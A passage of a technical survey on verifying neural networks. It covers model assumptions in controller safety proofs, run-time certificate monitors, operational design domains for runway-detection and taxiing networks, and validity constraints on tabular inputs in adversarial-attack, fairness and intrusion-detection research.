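An input set derived from dynamics can miss real inputs when the model of the motion is wrong. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) encountered this problem with highway driving in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. Their model is more realistic than the cruise-control example because the other car may brake and accelerate. However, the networks had learned to drive in a simulator that did not match the written specification behind the model. The team tried to repair the mismatch but still found many counterexamples.

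The table gives the main assumptions behind each proof and an event that would break one of them.

| Proof | Assumed about the world | An event outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Teuber and colleagues, cruise control | The car ahead holds its speed; full braking is always available | The car ahead brakes |
| Teuber and colleagues, vertical | The intruder flies level; the pilot complies with at least a stated acceleration | The intruder starts to descend |
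| Julian and Kochenderfer, vertical | The intruder flies level; the pilot's acceleration stays within the chosen range | The pilot ignores the advice |
| *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* | Both speeds are constant; the intruder flies straight | The intruder turns |
| Sirman and colleagues | The body behaves as one well-mixed volume, with known rates of absorption and elimination | The patient's kidney function declines |
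| Prebet and colleagues | One straight lane; braking never falls below a stated minimum | Ice on the road |

### Checking a certificate at run time

For many systems, nobody can derive an invariant by hand, so researchers often train a second network as a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the state that is at least zero on every initial state, is negative on every unsafe state, and cannot fall below zero as the system moves. The states with h ≥ 0 therefore form an invariant. Training does not guarantee that h meets these conditions, so a verifier has to check them, and the computation required rises steeply with the size of the network and the number of state variables.

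*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks the certificate only near the states the system visits. At each step, a monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a chosen time. If that region contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more. Otherwise, it finds the nearby part of the boundary where h = 0 and verifies the certificate there, one linear piece at a time. If a check fails, a backup controller can take over.

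Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another. Advance verification of one certificate network, which had eight layers of 16 neurons, had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100 milliseconds between commands. For the same network, it raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead. An alarm means that the certificate fails at some state the satellite could reach, though the satellite might never have gone there. The monitor doesn't require knowledge of how the controller works, but it still relies on a model of the motion and on known limits to the thrust. Henzinger and colleagues warn that the backup may have too little time to act if the system is already near the edge of the invariant.

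*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the model is wrong. Its monitor checks for signs that a certificate no longer holds in the real environment. The systems it considers behave randomly, and the certificate's value must fall by a required amount on average. One step with a smaller fall or a rise doesn't show that the certificate has failed, so the monitor accumulates evidence by betting. It starts with one unit of imaginary money, bets that the value will fall by less than required, and raises an alarm if the money reaches 20 units. While the certificate holds, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

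The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, not to missed failures. In a simulated building that lost 12% of its heating, the version that gives more weight to evidence from similar states detected the fault in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations. Two versions that ignored similarity never detected it. In another system, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened the controller's commands by 5%. This violated the certificate's condition at every step, but the best monitor raised an alarm in only 19 of 50 runs.

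## Operational design domains

The proofs for controlled systems rely on assumptions about the surroundings, such as an intruder that flies level or a road without ice. Engineers record these conditions in an operational design domain (ODD). If a network takes only a few physical quantities as input, the ODD can serve directly as the precondition, because a limit on distance or speed is already a limit on an input. The precondition is harder to specify for a network that takes camera images, because the ODD describes the scene in front of the camera and engineers still have to work out which images that scene can produce.

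### Definitions and standards

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from driving automation. J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE that defines levels of driving automation, describes an ODD as the conditions under which a driving system or feature is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include the environment, the location, the time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) still uses this wording.

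Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* that a later road-vehicle standard, ISO 34503, distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real-world conditions a system may encounter. Nobody can specify the target domain in full, so the designer chooses an ODD as close to it as possible and has to ensure that the system switches off outside the ODD. If the switch-off works, the valid inputs V are only those that arise inside the ODD.

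The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the J3016 definition for aircraft. Its version has similar wording but applies to an "AI/ML constituent", the part of a system that contains the machine-learning models, rather than to the whole system.

In late 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", so the assurance does not cover operation outside that domain.

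Developers get little help with defining an operational design domain (ODD). According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's guidance relies on an operational domain for the whole system and a separate ODD for the machine-learning constituent, but doesn't tell developers how to define either. The paper proposes a table format for both. ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard on certifying machine learning in aircraft, was still unpublished when Cappi and colleagues wrote in 2024, and they worked from their own interpretation of it.

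### The landing cone

An ODD usually lists attributes and their permitted values. Torens and Gupta (2025) give examples for aircraft: an altitude range, lighting, rain, snow, fog, a boundary on the map, and operation only between 10 am and 2 pm.

Cappi and colleagues worked through a longer example, a system that helps an aircraft land by finding the runway in images from a camera in its nose. One network draws a box around the runway, a second stage locates the runway's four corners, and a conventional algorithm computes the aircraft's position from them. The ODD starts with six parameters that together define a "generic landing approach cone". Distances and path angles are measured relative to the aiming point, a marked spot 300 metres past the start of the runway.

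| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | distance to the aiming point, measured along the runway's centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | slope of the line between the aircraft and the aiming point | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | angle between that line and the centreline, seen from above | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | aircraft's heading relative to the runway's | −10° to 10° |
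| Pitch | tilt of the nose relative to the horizontal | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | sideways bank | −10° to 10° |

At 3 nautical miles (5.6 km), these ranges allow the aircraft to be up to about 390 metres to either side of the centreline and between 210 and 370 metres above the runway. At the near end, they allow about 10 metres to either side and a height of 6 to 10 metres.

Cappi and colleagues then added conditions without numerical ranges. The runway must have a "piano", the pattern of stripes near its start. The aircraft may be inside only one runway's approach cone, because an object detector cannot determine which of two parallel runways the pilot intends to use. The whole runway must be visible in the image, and the landing must take place in clear daylight without clouds or precipitation.

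The developers narrowed the ODD to daylight conditions because they generated most of their images with Google Earth Studio, which could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights. They no longer needed the restriction when they added Microsoft Flight Simulator as a second source of images. An ODD can therefore reflect what its developers were able to simulate as well as what the operation requires.

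Because the parameters are physical, a reader can check them against each other. An aircraft less than 300 metres (0.16 nautical miles) from the aiming point has already passed the start of the runway, so a forward-facing camera can't see the whole runway. The shortest distances in the range therefore conflict with the visibility condition. The pitch range also looks too narrow, since airliners commonly fly the final approach with the nose slightly above the horizontal. The range makes more sense if it describes a camera that points slightly downwards.

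The six ranges also allow every combination of values, including many that no pilot would fly. Cappi and colleagues recommend adding typical trajectories, such as a crosswind landing in which the pilot points the nose into the wind and later straightens it.

### From daylight to pixels

An ODD might be stated as "clear daylight, three miles out". Let W be the set of world states that satisfy this condition. Each state w includes the aircraft's position, the sun, the runway and everything else in view. Let g be the process by which light and the camera turn a state into an image. To cover the ODD, the verified set X must contain g(w) for every w in W.

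Nobody has an exact formula for g, which depends on how every surface reflects light and how the camera responds. The ODD also leaves most of the scene unspecified, including the colour of the grass, tyre marks on the tarmac and buildings beside the runway, all of which affect the pixels.

Bounding each pixel by its range across all permitted scenes is a poor substitute for g, because the resulting box contains almost every possible image, including the textureless and noisy ones that verifiers return as off-domain counterexamples. A runway 45 metres wide spans less than half a degree at three miles, and the yaw range alone can move it across 20 degrees of the camera's view. A given pixel may therefore show tarmac in one image and white paint, grass or sky in the next, so its range runs from nearly black to nearly white.

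Cappi and colleagues had the same difficulty when they first tried to express their ODD in terms of images. They defined it as the infinite set of all images that could be seen during a landing on any of a very large set of runways, and called this definition "unexploitable". The definition describes V correctly but gives a verifier no constraints to work with.

### Geometry, brightness and data

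Geometry provides part of the missing translation. If a runway corner is a metres to the right of the camera, b metres above it and c metres ahead, it appears at

*(f·a/c, f·b/c)*

relative to the centre of the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The aircraft's position and attitude determine a, b and c. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide appears about 16 pixels wide at three nautical miles and 49 pixels wide at one. By applying this projection across the approach cone, an engineer can work out where the runway may appear and what shape it may have.

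The projection restricts the runway's outline but not the colours inside or around it, so a verifier for a network that reads pixels still lacks most of the constraints it needs. The engineer could put a rendering program in front of the network and verify the two together over the six parameters, but the proof would cover the program's images and not the camera's.

Cappi and colleagues also suggest translating weather into image properties such as brightness and contrast, each with a permitted range and an expected distribution. The distribution can depend on the airport, since Toulouse and Montreal have different weather. Average brightness is easy to specify for a verifier because it is a weighted sum of the pixels, so its limits are two linear constraints. Contrast, if measured as the standard deviation of the pixels, gives a nonlinear constraint that most verifiers don't accept. Even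 with both properties constrained, X would contain noise, because random pixels can have the same average and standard deviation as a daylight photograph.

A domain specification is more informative if it describes what the images contain. Cappi and colleagues sort visible features by their importance to a human looking for a runway. The runway's four-sided shape and main markings are essential, while a control tower or tyre marks only support the identification. The colour of the surrounding land should make no difference, and cars or a central divider indicate a motorway. These descriptions are hard to turn into constraints, because checking whether an image contains a "piano" (the striped markings at the runway threshold) requires another image-recognition program. The list also changes with distance, since from far away the markings disappear and a motorway can look much like a runway.

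The remaining option is to represent the ODD with data. Cappi and colleagues require a dataset to cover the ODD (completeness) and to follow the specified distribution of each parameter (representativeness). They applied these requirements to LARD, a public dataset of runway images. Its synthetic training images cover positions throughout the approach cone, but few show the runway at close range. In the real images, the runway tends to appear further towards the bottom right, apparently because of the cameras' position in the cockpit.

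These checks give limited evidence about real landings. Cappi and colleagues compared the training set with the test set, which they assumed represents the ODD faithfully, but the same software generated most of both sets. They left for future work the question of whether synthetic images can stand in for real ones. A training set that covers the cone can also include images from outside it. Dario and colleagues found that only about 64% of LARD's training images were inside the cone.

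Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, observe that engineers of complex autonomous systems often formalise only part of the ODD and rely on the collected dataset to define the rest. Hodge and colleagues therefore treat the region that a model has learned as an approximation of the ODD, with gaps where data were scarce or training failed.

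### Conditions that the system cannot observe

Switching a system off outside its ODD requires a run-time monitor that can detect the boundary. If two world states give the monitor the same sensor readings but only one is inside the ODD, the monitor has to accept both or reject both. Accepting both lets the system operate outside its ODD, while rejecting both makes it unavailable in conditions it was designed for.

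The landing ODD has this problem when the monitor receives no weather data. Satellite positioning and motion sensors can show whether an aircraft is inside the approach cone, but not whether it is flying through fog. The camera could provide some evidence, but fog may affect the monitor's reading of the image as well as the network's.

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, therefore learn the boundary in terms of quantities that the system can measure in service. Their example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline while it taxis. The network reads images from a camera on the wing, and a controller uses its estimates to steer. The method has four steps:

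1. The engineer describes the surroundings as a probability distribution, using a programming language called Scenic. For TaxiNet, the time ranges from 6 am to 6 pm, and the aircraft starts up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off its direction. It rains in a third of the runs, and only with certain types of cloud.
2. A flight simulator runs the whole system, including the network. Torfah and colleagues ran 500 simulations and checked whether the aircraft came within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and then stayed there.
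3. The software discards everything that the aircraft could not observe reliably in service. It cuts the remaining data into short windows and labels each one according to what happened afterwards. A window counted as safe if, after a delay of five time steps, the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of the next ten.
4. A learning algorithm fits a decision tree, which predicts safety through a series of simple tests on values such as the time and cloud type. Torfah and colleagues adjusted the training to miss fewer dangerous situations, at the cost of more false alarms.

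The delay in the third step gives the aircraft time to react, because an alarm raised as it leaves the runway would be too late.

The first tree raised most of its alarms in clear weather between noon and 6 pm. In those conditions, the aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make errors, and the aircraft left the runway in most simulations. A person writing the ODD by hand would probably have listed clear daylight as the safest condition, as Cappi and colleagues did for landing.

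The aircraft still left the runway in many runs, near the markers at 1,000 feet, where black skid marks covered the centreline. The tree had no information about skid marks, so it could not distinguish these places from harmless ones. Torfah and colleagues added this information and trained a second tree, which handed control to a simulated human driver after ten time steps on skid marks and returned it to the network afterwards. A real aircraft would need a map of the skid marks or a sensor that detects them.

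### Testing and refining the learned ODD

*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) restates the formal definition of an ODD behind later work by Torfah and colleagues. Let σ be a sequence of observations, and let d be the number of time steps the monitor must look ahead. The ODD contains σ if, for every run of the system that could have produced σ, every continuation of d steps meets the safety requirement. This definition accounts for unobservable conditions. If the sensors can't detect skid marks, for example, σ belongs to the ODD only if the system stays safe both with and without them.

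A tree learned from a limited number of simulations will only approximate this set, so the next stage is conformance testing. The engineer runs the monitor in new simulations and compares its predictions with what happens. Missed dangers and false alarms become new training examples, and the algorithm fits another tree. The cycle repeats until the monitor is good enough or stops improving.

Cluitmans tried a version of this loop on a simulated car that had to avoid a parked one, with 50 cycles of 2,000 runs each. In the easiest scenario, the tree only needed to check whether both cars were in the same lane, and no collisions occurred. In the hardest, the car had to pull out from a space behind the parked one. Collisions were rare, but in some later cycles the monitor raised an alarm in almost every run. Such a monitor makes the system safe mainly by preventing it from operating. The formal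 definition makes this outcome more likely, because it excludes an observation if a single continuation is unsafe, even if 99.9% of the others are safe.

The guarantee is statistical. With enough data, the monitor will probably be right about most situations drawn from the simulated distribution, but the guarantee does not cover conditions that the Scenic program leaves out. The data for TaxiNet were also sparse. Torfah and colleagues calculate that even a coarse division of time, cloud, rain, starting position and skid marks gives 6,144 combinations. Only the presence of skid marks can change during a run, so each run covers at most two combinations, and 500 simulations could have covered at most 1,000.

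A learned ODD also differs from the ODD in J3016 because it describes where the finished system works rather than where its designers intended it to work. It changes whenever they retrain the network. For example, retraining TaxiNet on images from clear afternoons removed the harmful effect of the shadows, so the alarms for those hours would no longer be necessary. A learned ODD still does not solve the translation problem, because its conditions concern time and weather rather than pixels.

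### System level or input level

Researchers disagree about whether an ODD should describe the system's surroundings or the network's inputs. Dario and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to inconsistent use of the term. Some authors use it for the conditions engineers would ideally expect, and others use it for the conditions engineers can actually specify.

Pilots, regulators and engineers can read a system-level ODD and argue about its limits. A monitor can check many of the ODD's conditions with fixed rules and sensors other than the camera, and Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify such rules. However, dirt on the lens, for example, can make the image unusable even when every listed condition holds.

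*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines the ODD through the data that the machine-learning component receives. Engineers can compare a dataset with limits on this data, and a verifier can use the limits if they are simple enough. However, the limits are hard to justify. Dario and colleagues note that engineers often choose machine learning because nobody can specify the operating domain well, so a complete specification of the inputs is an unlikely starting point.

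Cappi and colleagues describe the domain at both the system level and the input level, and revise one description when the other proves unworkable, as they did with parallel runways. EASA's separation of the operational domain from the constituent's ODD also allows for both. For a proof, the system-level description determines which images matter, and the input-level description defines the input set X over which the verifier checks the property.

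When the system-level operational design domain (ODD) is translated into a set X of valid network inputs, X has to include every image that the permitted conditions can produce. Suppose that the ODD allows light haze, but the engineers set the contrast limits using images taken in clear air. An aircraft flying through haze passes the system-level check, but its camera images fall outside X. The network continues to operate, but the proof no longer applies. A second monitor could reject those images, but the system would then be unavailable in weather that its ODD allows.

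## Validity constraints on tabular and structured data

An input-level domain X is easier to specify for named table columns than for pixels. A loan application, for example, has columns for income, debts and accounts, and the lender already knows rules that connect them. Engineers can add these rules, called validity constraints, to the range allowed for each column, so that X excludes records no applicant could have.

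### Impossible records inside a box

If one column holds the number of accounts an applicant has ever had and another the number still open, both from 0 to 40, about half of the combinations are impossible, because nobody can have more open accounts than accounts in total. Housing status in one-hot form might take up five more columns, one for each category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Only five of the 32 combinations of 0s and 1s are valid. A column for total debt rules out even more, because it must equal the sum of the separate debts. The records that satisfy this equation form a thin surface inside the box defined by the column ranges, like the data manifold of images, except that here the engineer knows the surface's equation.

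Much of the work on such rules comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model err. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed this research and described the main kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed features | An applicant can't change their date of birth |
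| Data types and ranges | Age is a whole number from 0 to 120 |
| One-hot groups | Exactly one housing flag is 1 |
| Relations between features | Total debt = mortgage debt + credit card debt |

Holding a feature such as date of birth fixed limits what an attacker can change, but it does not determine which records are valid, because an applicant with a different date of birth is still a possible applicant. This constraint therefore belongs in a robustness query, which compares a record with altered copies of it, but not in a property about all applicants.

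### A grammar for the rules

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, write all these constraints in one small grammar:

*ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}*

*ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ*

The first line defines a constraint ω, which can compare two numerical expressions (⪰ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >), limit a feature to a list of values, or join two constraints with "and" or "or". The second line defines a numerical expression ψ, which can be a constant c, a feature f, the original value xᵢ of a feature, or two expressions joined by one of the four arithmetic operations (⊕). For example, the constraint f = xᵢ keeps a feature at its original value, and a ≤ 0 ∨ b > 0 expresses "if a > 0 then b > 0".

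Let Ω be the full set of constraints for a dataset. The changes δ that an attacker may make to a record x are then:

*Δ(x) = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω}*

Ordinary local robustness uses only the first condition, which limits the size of the change. Adding the second condition can only remove points, so it can't make a model less robust. The remaining points may be scattered. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) found that constraints sometimes confined an attack to small regions around an input, which they compare to "archipelagos".

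### A loan record under attack

Take an applicant with 5 of credit card debt, a car loan of 10 and total debt of 15, all in thousands of dollars. The applicant earns 50, so the debt ratio is 0.30. They rent their home and have had five accounts, four of them still open. A one-neuron network computes a risk score:

*s = ReLU(2 × total − card − 20)*

The lender rejects any application with a score of 2 or more, and this one scores 5. The required property is that the applicant stays rejected as long as the income and car loan stay fixed and no debt or account figure changes by more than 2.

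An attack that ignores the constraints can raise the card debt to 7 and lower the total to 13. The score then falls to zero, and the lender approves the loan. The attack can also change the open accounts to 6 and the housing flags to 0.6 for renting and 0.4 for owning. All these values lie within the column ranges, but the record could not describe a real applicant.

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) steers an attack towards valid records by turning each constraint into a penalty. The penalty is zero if the record satisfies the constraint and grows with the size of the violation. When two constraints are joined by "and", their penalties are added; when they are joined by "or", the smaller penalty is used. The table shows the penalties for the altered record and how an engineer could express each constraint for a verifier.

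| Constraint | Penalty for the altered record | Form for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| total = card + car | \|13 − 17\| = 4 | Two linear inequalities |
| open ≤ accounts | max(0, 6 − 5) = 1 | One linear inequality, two integer variables |
| ratio = total / income | \|0.30 − 13/50\| = 0.04 | ratio × income = total, which is non-linear |
| each housing flag is 0 or 1 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | Two 0-or-1 variables |
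| rent + own = 1 | \|0.6 + 0.4 − 1\| = 0 | One linear equation |

The attack follows the gradient of the model's error minus the sum of the penalties, which is 5.84 here. The wrong ratio contributes only 0.04 of that sum, so unless the engineer rescales the features, its penalty does little to steer the attack toward correcting it.

A repair step satisfies an equation of the form f = ψ exactly by overwriting f with the value of ψ. In this example, the total becomes 17 and the ratio becomes 0.34. The repaired record is valid, but its score rises to 7, so the attack fails.

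Penalties alone don't guarantee a valid record. Simonetto and colleagues also tested a genetic search called MOEVA, which minimises constraint violations as one of three objectives. On one loan model, its output satisfied one equation 32% of the time and another 8% of the time. The gradient attacks, which used repair, satisfied both every time. Repairing inequalities remains an open problem.

### The same record in a verifier

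A verifier needs the constraints themselves, because a penalty only guides a search. In the loan example, the engineer can substitute card + 10 for the total. The score becomes ReLU(2 × (card + 10) − card − 20), which equals the card debt. That debt is between 3 and 7, so the score is at least 3 and the applicant stays rejected. With only the box bounds, the verifier would have returned the invalid record with a card debt of 7 and a total of 13. The substitution also removes a column, and because it is linear, the engineer can build it into the first layer's weights.

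Whole numbers and flags require a solver that handles integer variables. *FETA* (2022), which checks the fairness of ReLU networks, uses a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a verifier accepts only continuous inputs, the engineer can let the number of accounts take fractional values. Any proof still covers every real applicant, but the verifier may return a counterexample with 4.5 accounts. For a one-hot group, the engineer can instead run one query per category, with the flags fixed. The number of queries multiplies with each group, so seven groups of five categories would need 78,125 queries.

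Products and ratios of columns are harder. In this local query, income is fixed at 50, so ratio = total / 50 is linear. If the property covers all applicants, income varies and the constraint is nonlinear. It can be approximated by linear inequalities that enclose it. For ratios from 0 to 1 and incomes from 20 to 100, the standard enclosure allows an applicant with an income of 50 and a ratio of 0.30 to have total debt anywhere from 6 to 30, although the true figure is 15. Restricting the query to incomes from 45 to 55 narrows this range to between 13.5 and 16.5, but covering all applicants then takes more queries. The Mosaic algorithm of Teuber and colleagues uses the same kind of enclosure.

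The difficulty is common in practice. Simonetto and colleagues list ten relations between columns for a dataset of Lending Club loans, and seven of them are non-linear.

### Rules from experts and rules from data

In many domains, an expert can write the constraints by hand. Simonetto and colleagues use 14 for a dataset of phishing links, including the rule that a web address is at least as long as its hostname, and 360 for records of network traffic. Some of the traffic constraints follow from the maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes, which gives the linear rule bytes ≤ 1,500 × packets. In the loan dataset, however, the column ranges are the extreme values in the training data, so that part of the domain is fitted to data rather than specified by an expert.

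Sheatsley and colleagues mine rules from data with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. It starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a record violates. Suppose the data contain only remote login (SSH) over the protocol TCP, clock synchronisation (NTP) over the protocol UDP, and name lookup (DNS) over both. The two surviving rules are that UDP traffic is never SSH and that TCP traffic is never NTP.

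Suppose the data contain no DNS over TCP, which is legitimate but less common than DNS over UDP. No record violates the rule that all TCP traffic is SSH, so the algorithm keeps the rule. An engineer who adds this rule to the precondition removes valid traffic from X. The verifier could then prove the property even if the network misclassified every DNS request over TCP.

If the mining algorithm considers every possible rule, the resulting rules accept only the training records. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore allowed only the most permissive kind of rule. They first reduced a network-intrusion dataset from 41 features to 11, because the running time grows exponentially with the number of features. Rules mined from the training data rejected 401 genuine test records (1.7%) on the intrusion dataset and 0.45% on a phishing dataset. When the team mined the full datasets instead, the number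 of intrusion rules fell from 5,874 to 5,330. If both runs started from the same candidates, the extra records disproved 544 rules that every training record had satisfied.

### Tolerating exceptions

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, mine a different kind of rule, called a denial constraint, which lists conditions that can't all hold for a pair of records. Using a training record as one of the pair turns the constraint into a rule about a single new record. In a bank's marketing data, for example, a client whom the bank has never contacted can't have a known result from an earlier campaign. The mining tool keeps a rule even if up to 1% of the training data breaks it. This prevents one mistyped record from eliminating a useful rule, but it also means that some accepted rules have known exceptions.

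For speed, the tool compares each column only with the same column in the other record, so it can't directly express the rule open ≤ accounts. It can approximate the rule in steps, such as "no record has more than six open accounts and fewer than six in total". For a verifier, each step is an "or" between two bounds, and thousands of steps create a very large number of cases.

To measure the quality of mined rules on the bank data, Ben-Tov and colleagues counted how many genuine test records satisfied all the rules. They then altered each of these records to violate one of four expert rules and counted how often the mined rules detected the violation.

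| Rule set | Number of rules | Genuine records accepted | Broken records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% |

The team chose the set of rules with the best balance between the two measures. This choice suits an attack, which has to avoid impossible records. In a proof, a missing rule only makes X too large, but a false rule excludes valid records from it. A proof that used the chosen set as a precondition would not cover 11.7% of the bank's genuine test records. The equivalent sets would leave out 15.3% for a census dataset and 4.6% for a phishing dataset.

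Expert rules can be false too. One of the four for the bank data is that every student is single and at most 35. It holds for 99.8% of clients, but clients who aren't students satisfy it automatically, so the share of students who break it must be higher than 0.2%. An engineer can reduce the risk of including a false rule by starting with only the rules that are true by definition, such as sums, and adding another only when it is needed to exclude a counterexample. An expert then judges one rule against one record, which is easier than reviewing 5,000 mined rules.

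### How constraints change measured robustness

Sheatsley and colleagues tested whether constraints protect a model. They attacked intrusion and phishing models with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the model's error. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples broke the mined rules. A solver then tried to make each example valid by changing at most 20% of its features. If the solver failed, the team counted the example as correctly classified. On the phishing data, this procedure restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy, and they concluded that constraints make models more robust.

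Ben-Tov and colleagues obtained a different result on the same phishing data with rules mined in the same way. Their attack adjusts its step size to each column's range, respects data types throughout, and tries to change few features. It produced valid, misclassified examples for 87.6% of records, and for 77.7% before a solver repaired the examples. The earlier attacks reached at most 60%. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from using an attack designed for images. The models were not identical, so the comparison is inexact, but the 34% is weak evidence that constraints themselves protect a model.

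*Constrained Adaptive Attack* shows how much the choice of attack matters. Simonetto and colleagues attacked five types of model on four datasets, changing each record by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. They measured robust accuracy, the percentage of records that the model still classifies correctly under attack, and counted invalid examples as failed attacks. CPGD is an earlier gradient attack that penalizes constraint violations. CAPGD adds adaptive steps, a second starting point and repair. CAA runs CAPGD first, then the slower MOEVA search on any records where CAPGD fails. The table shows five of the 20 combinations.

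| Data and model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Intensive-care survival, TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 5.3% |
| Network traffic, RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| Network traffic, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The loan model looks perfectly robust when tested with CPGD alone, but CAA made it misclassify every record. The 2024 paper reports a robust accuracy of 68.3% under CPGD, while the 2023 paper reported 1.9% for the same type of model on the same loan data. The 2023 paper describes repair as part of CPGD, whereas the 2024 paper presents it as new in CAPGD, which may explain some of the difference.

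Adversarial training can improve robustness even if the training examples ignore the constraints. When Simonetto and colleagues retrained the models on examples from ordinary PGD, the loan model's robust accuracy against CAA rose from 0% to 63%. But the same training reduced another loan model's accuracy to 0% even without an attack.

### Failed attacks and proofs

A short search can make a model look robust under constraints. Among the network-traffic models, which seem to be the best evidence for such robustness, RLN still classified 94% of records correctly under the strongest attack with 100 rounds of genetic search. Its accuracy fell below 40% with 200 rounds and to zero with 1,000, so the shorter search had missed valid adversarial examples. TabTransformer still resisted the attack after 1,000 rounds, but this doesn't prove that no valid adversarial example exists within the permitted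 distance. A verifier could prove that by ruling out every record in the constrained set.

Omitting the validity constraints makes a model look robust when it is attacked but faulty when it is verified. An attack without the constraints produces mostly invalid records, which the evaluation counts as failed attacks. Simonetto and colleagues observed this when they built attacks on a substitute model without knowledge of the constraints, and none succeeded. A verifier without the constraints returns the invalid records as counterexamples.

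Many published attack results are hard to interpret for this reason. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 44 of the 53 studies in their review considered whether altered records were feasible. Data types and ranges were considered in 38 studies, fixed features in 33, and relations between features in only 28. Only 13 studies covered all three. Nineteen studies enforced relations explicitly, most with handwritten rules and five with rules mined automatically. Another approach, used in 13 studies, is to produce realistic records with a generative model, but the review cites evidence that up to 99% of records from such models can break the constraints.

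### Fairness certification

Verifiers already use validity constraints to check fairness. Individual fairness requires a model to treat two people alike if they differ only in a protected attribute such as sex or race. *Fairify* (2022) verifies this property with two copies of the network, one for each person, so the query has twice as many inputs. The precondition requires the two records to match except in the protected attribute, and the postcondition requires the same decision for both. Each column also has lower and upper limits taken from the training data, such as 1 to 100 working hours a week in census records.

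*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) describes PyFair, a tool that restricts whole-number and categorical inputs to finite lists of values and requires exactly one entry in each one-hot group to be 1. Without these constraints, the solver may return people who couldn't exist. If the network receives rescaled inputs, the constraints must be rescaled to match. For example, if total debt is divided by 20 and the separate debts by 10, total = card + car becomes 2 × total = card + car in the rescaled variables. The paper also notes that a proof about the encoded network doesn't automatically cover rounding errors in the software that runs it.

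Relations between columns can conflict with the fairness property. Census records often list a person's sex and their household relationship, such as husband or wife. Changing only the sex of a married man produces a female husband, which the census categories may not allow. Without a rule excluding such records, a verifier may report unfairness based on one that can't occur. Adding the rule leaves married men with no valid counterpart, so the proof succeeds for them without testing anything. To compare a husband with a wife, the engineer has to let the relationship column change along with sex, which changes the definition of fairness as well as the input set.

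### Network intrusion detection

Researchers have also applied verification to programs that detect attacks in network traffic. In *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues aim to make these detectors robust both to ordinary variation in traffic and to attackers who disguise malicious traffic. The usual method is to train on known attacks, generate variants that evade the detector, and train again.

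Neural networks that analyse network traffic often take statistical summaries of many packets as input. Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications* that real traffic must be well formed, but the usual attacks on these summaries ignore this requirement. Parts of it can be written as simple constraints, such as the linear constraint that the average packet size lies between the smallest and the largest, or the nonlinear constraint that total bytes equal the average packet size times the number of packets. Other requirements, such as the order of messages when a connection opens, may not be reflected in the summary, so a summary can satisfy every written constraint even though no real traffic could produce it.

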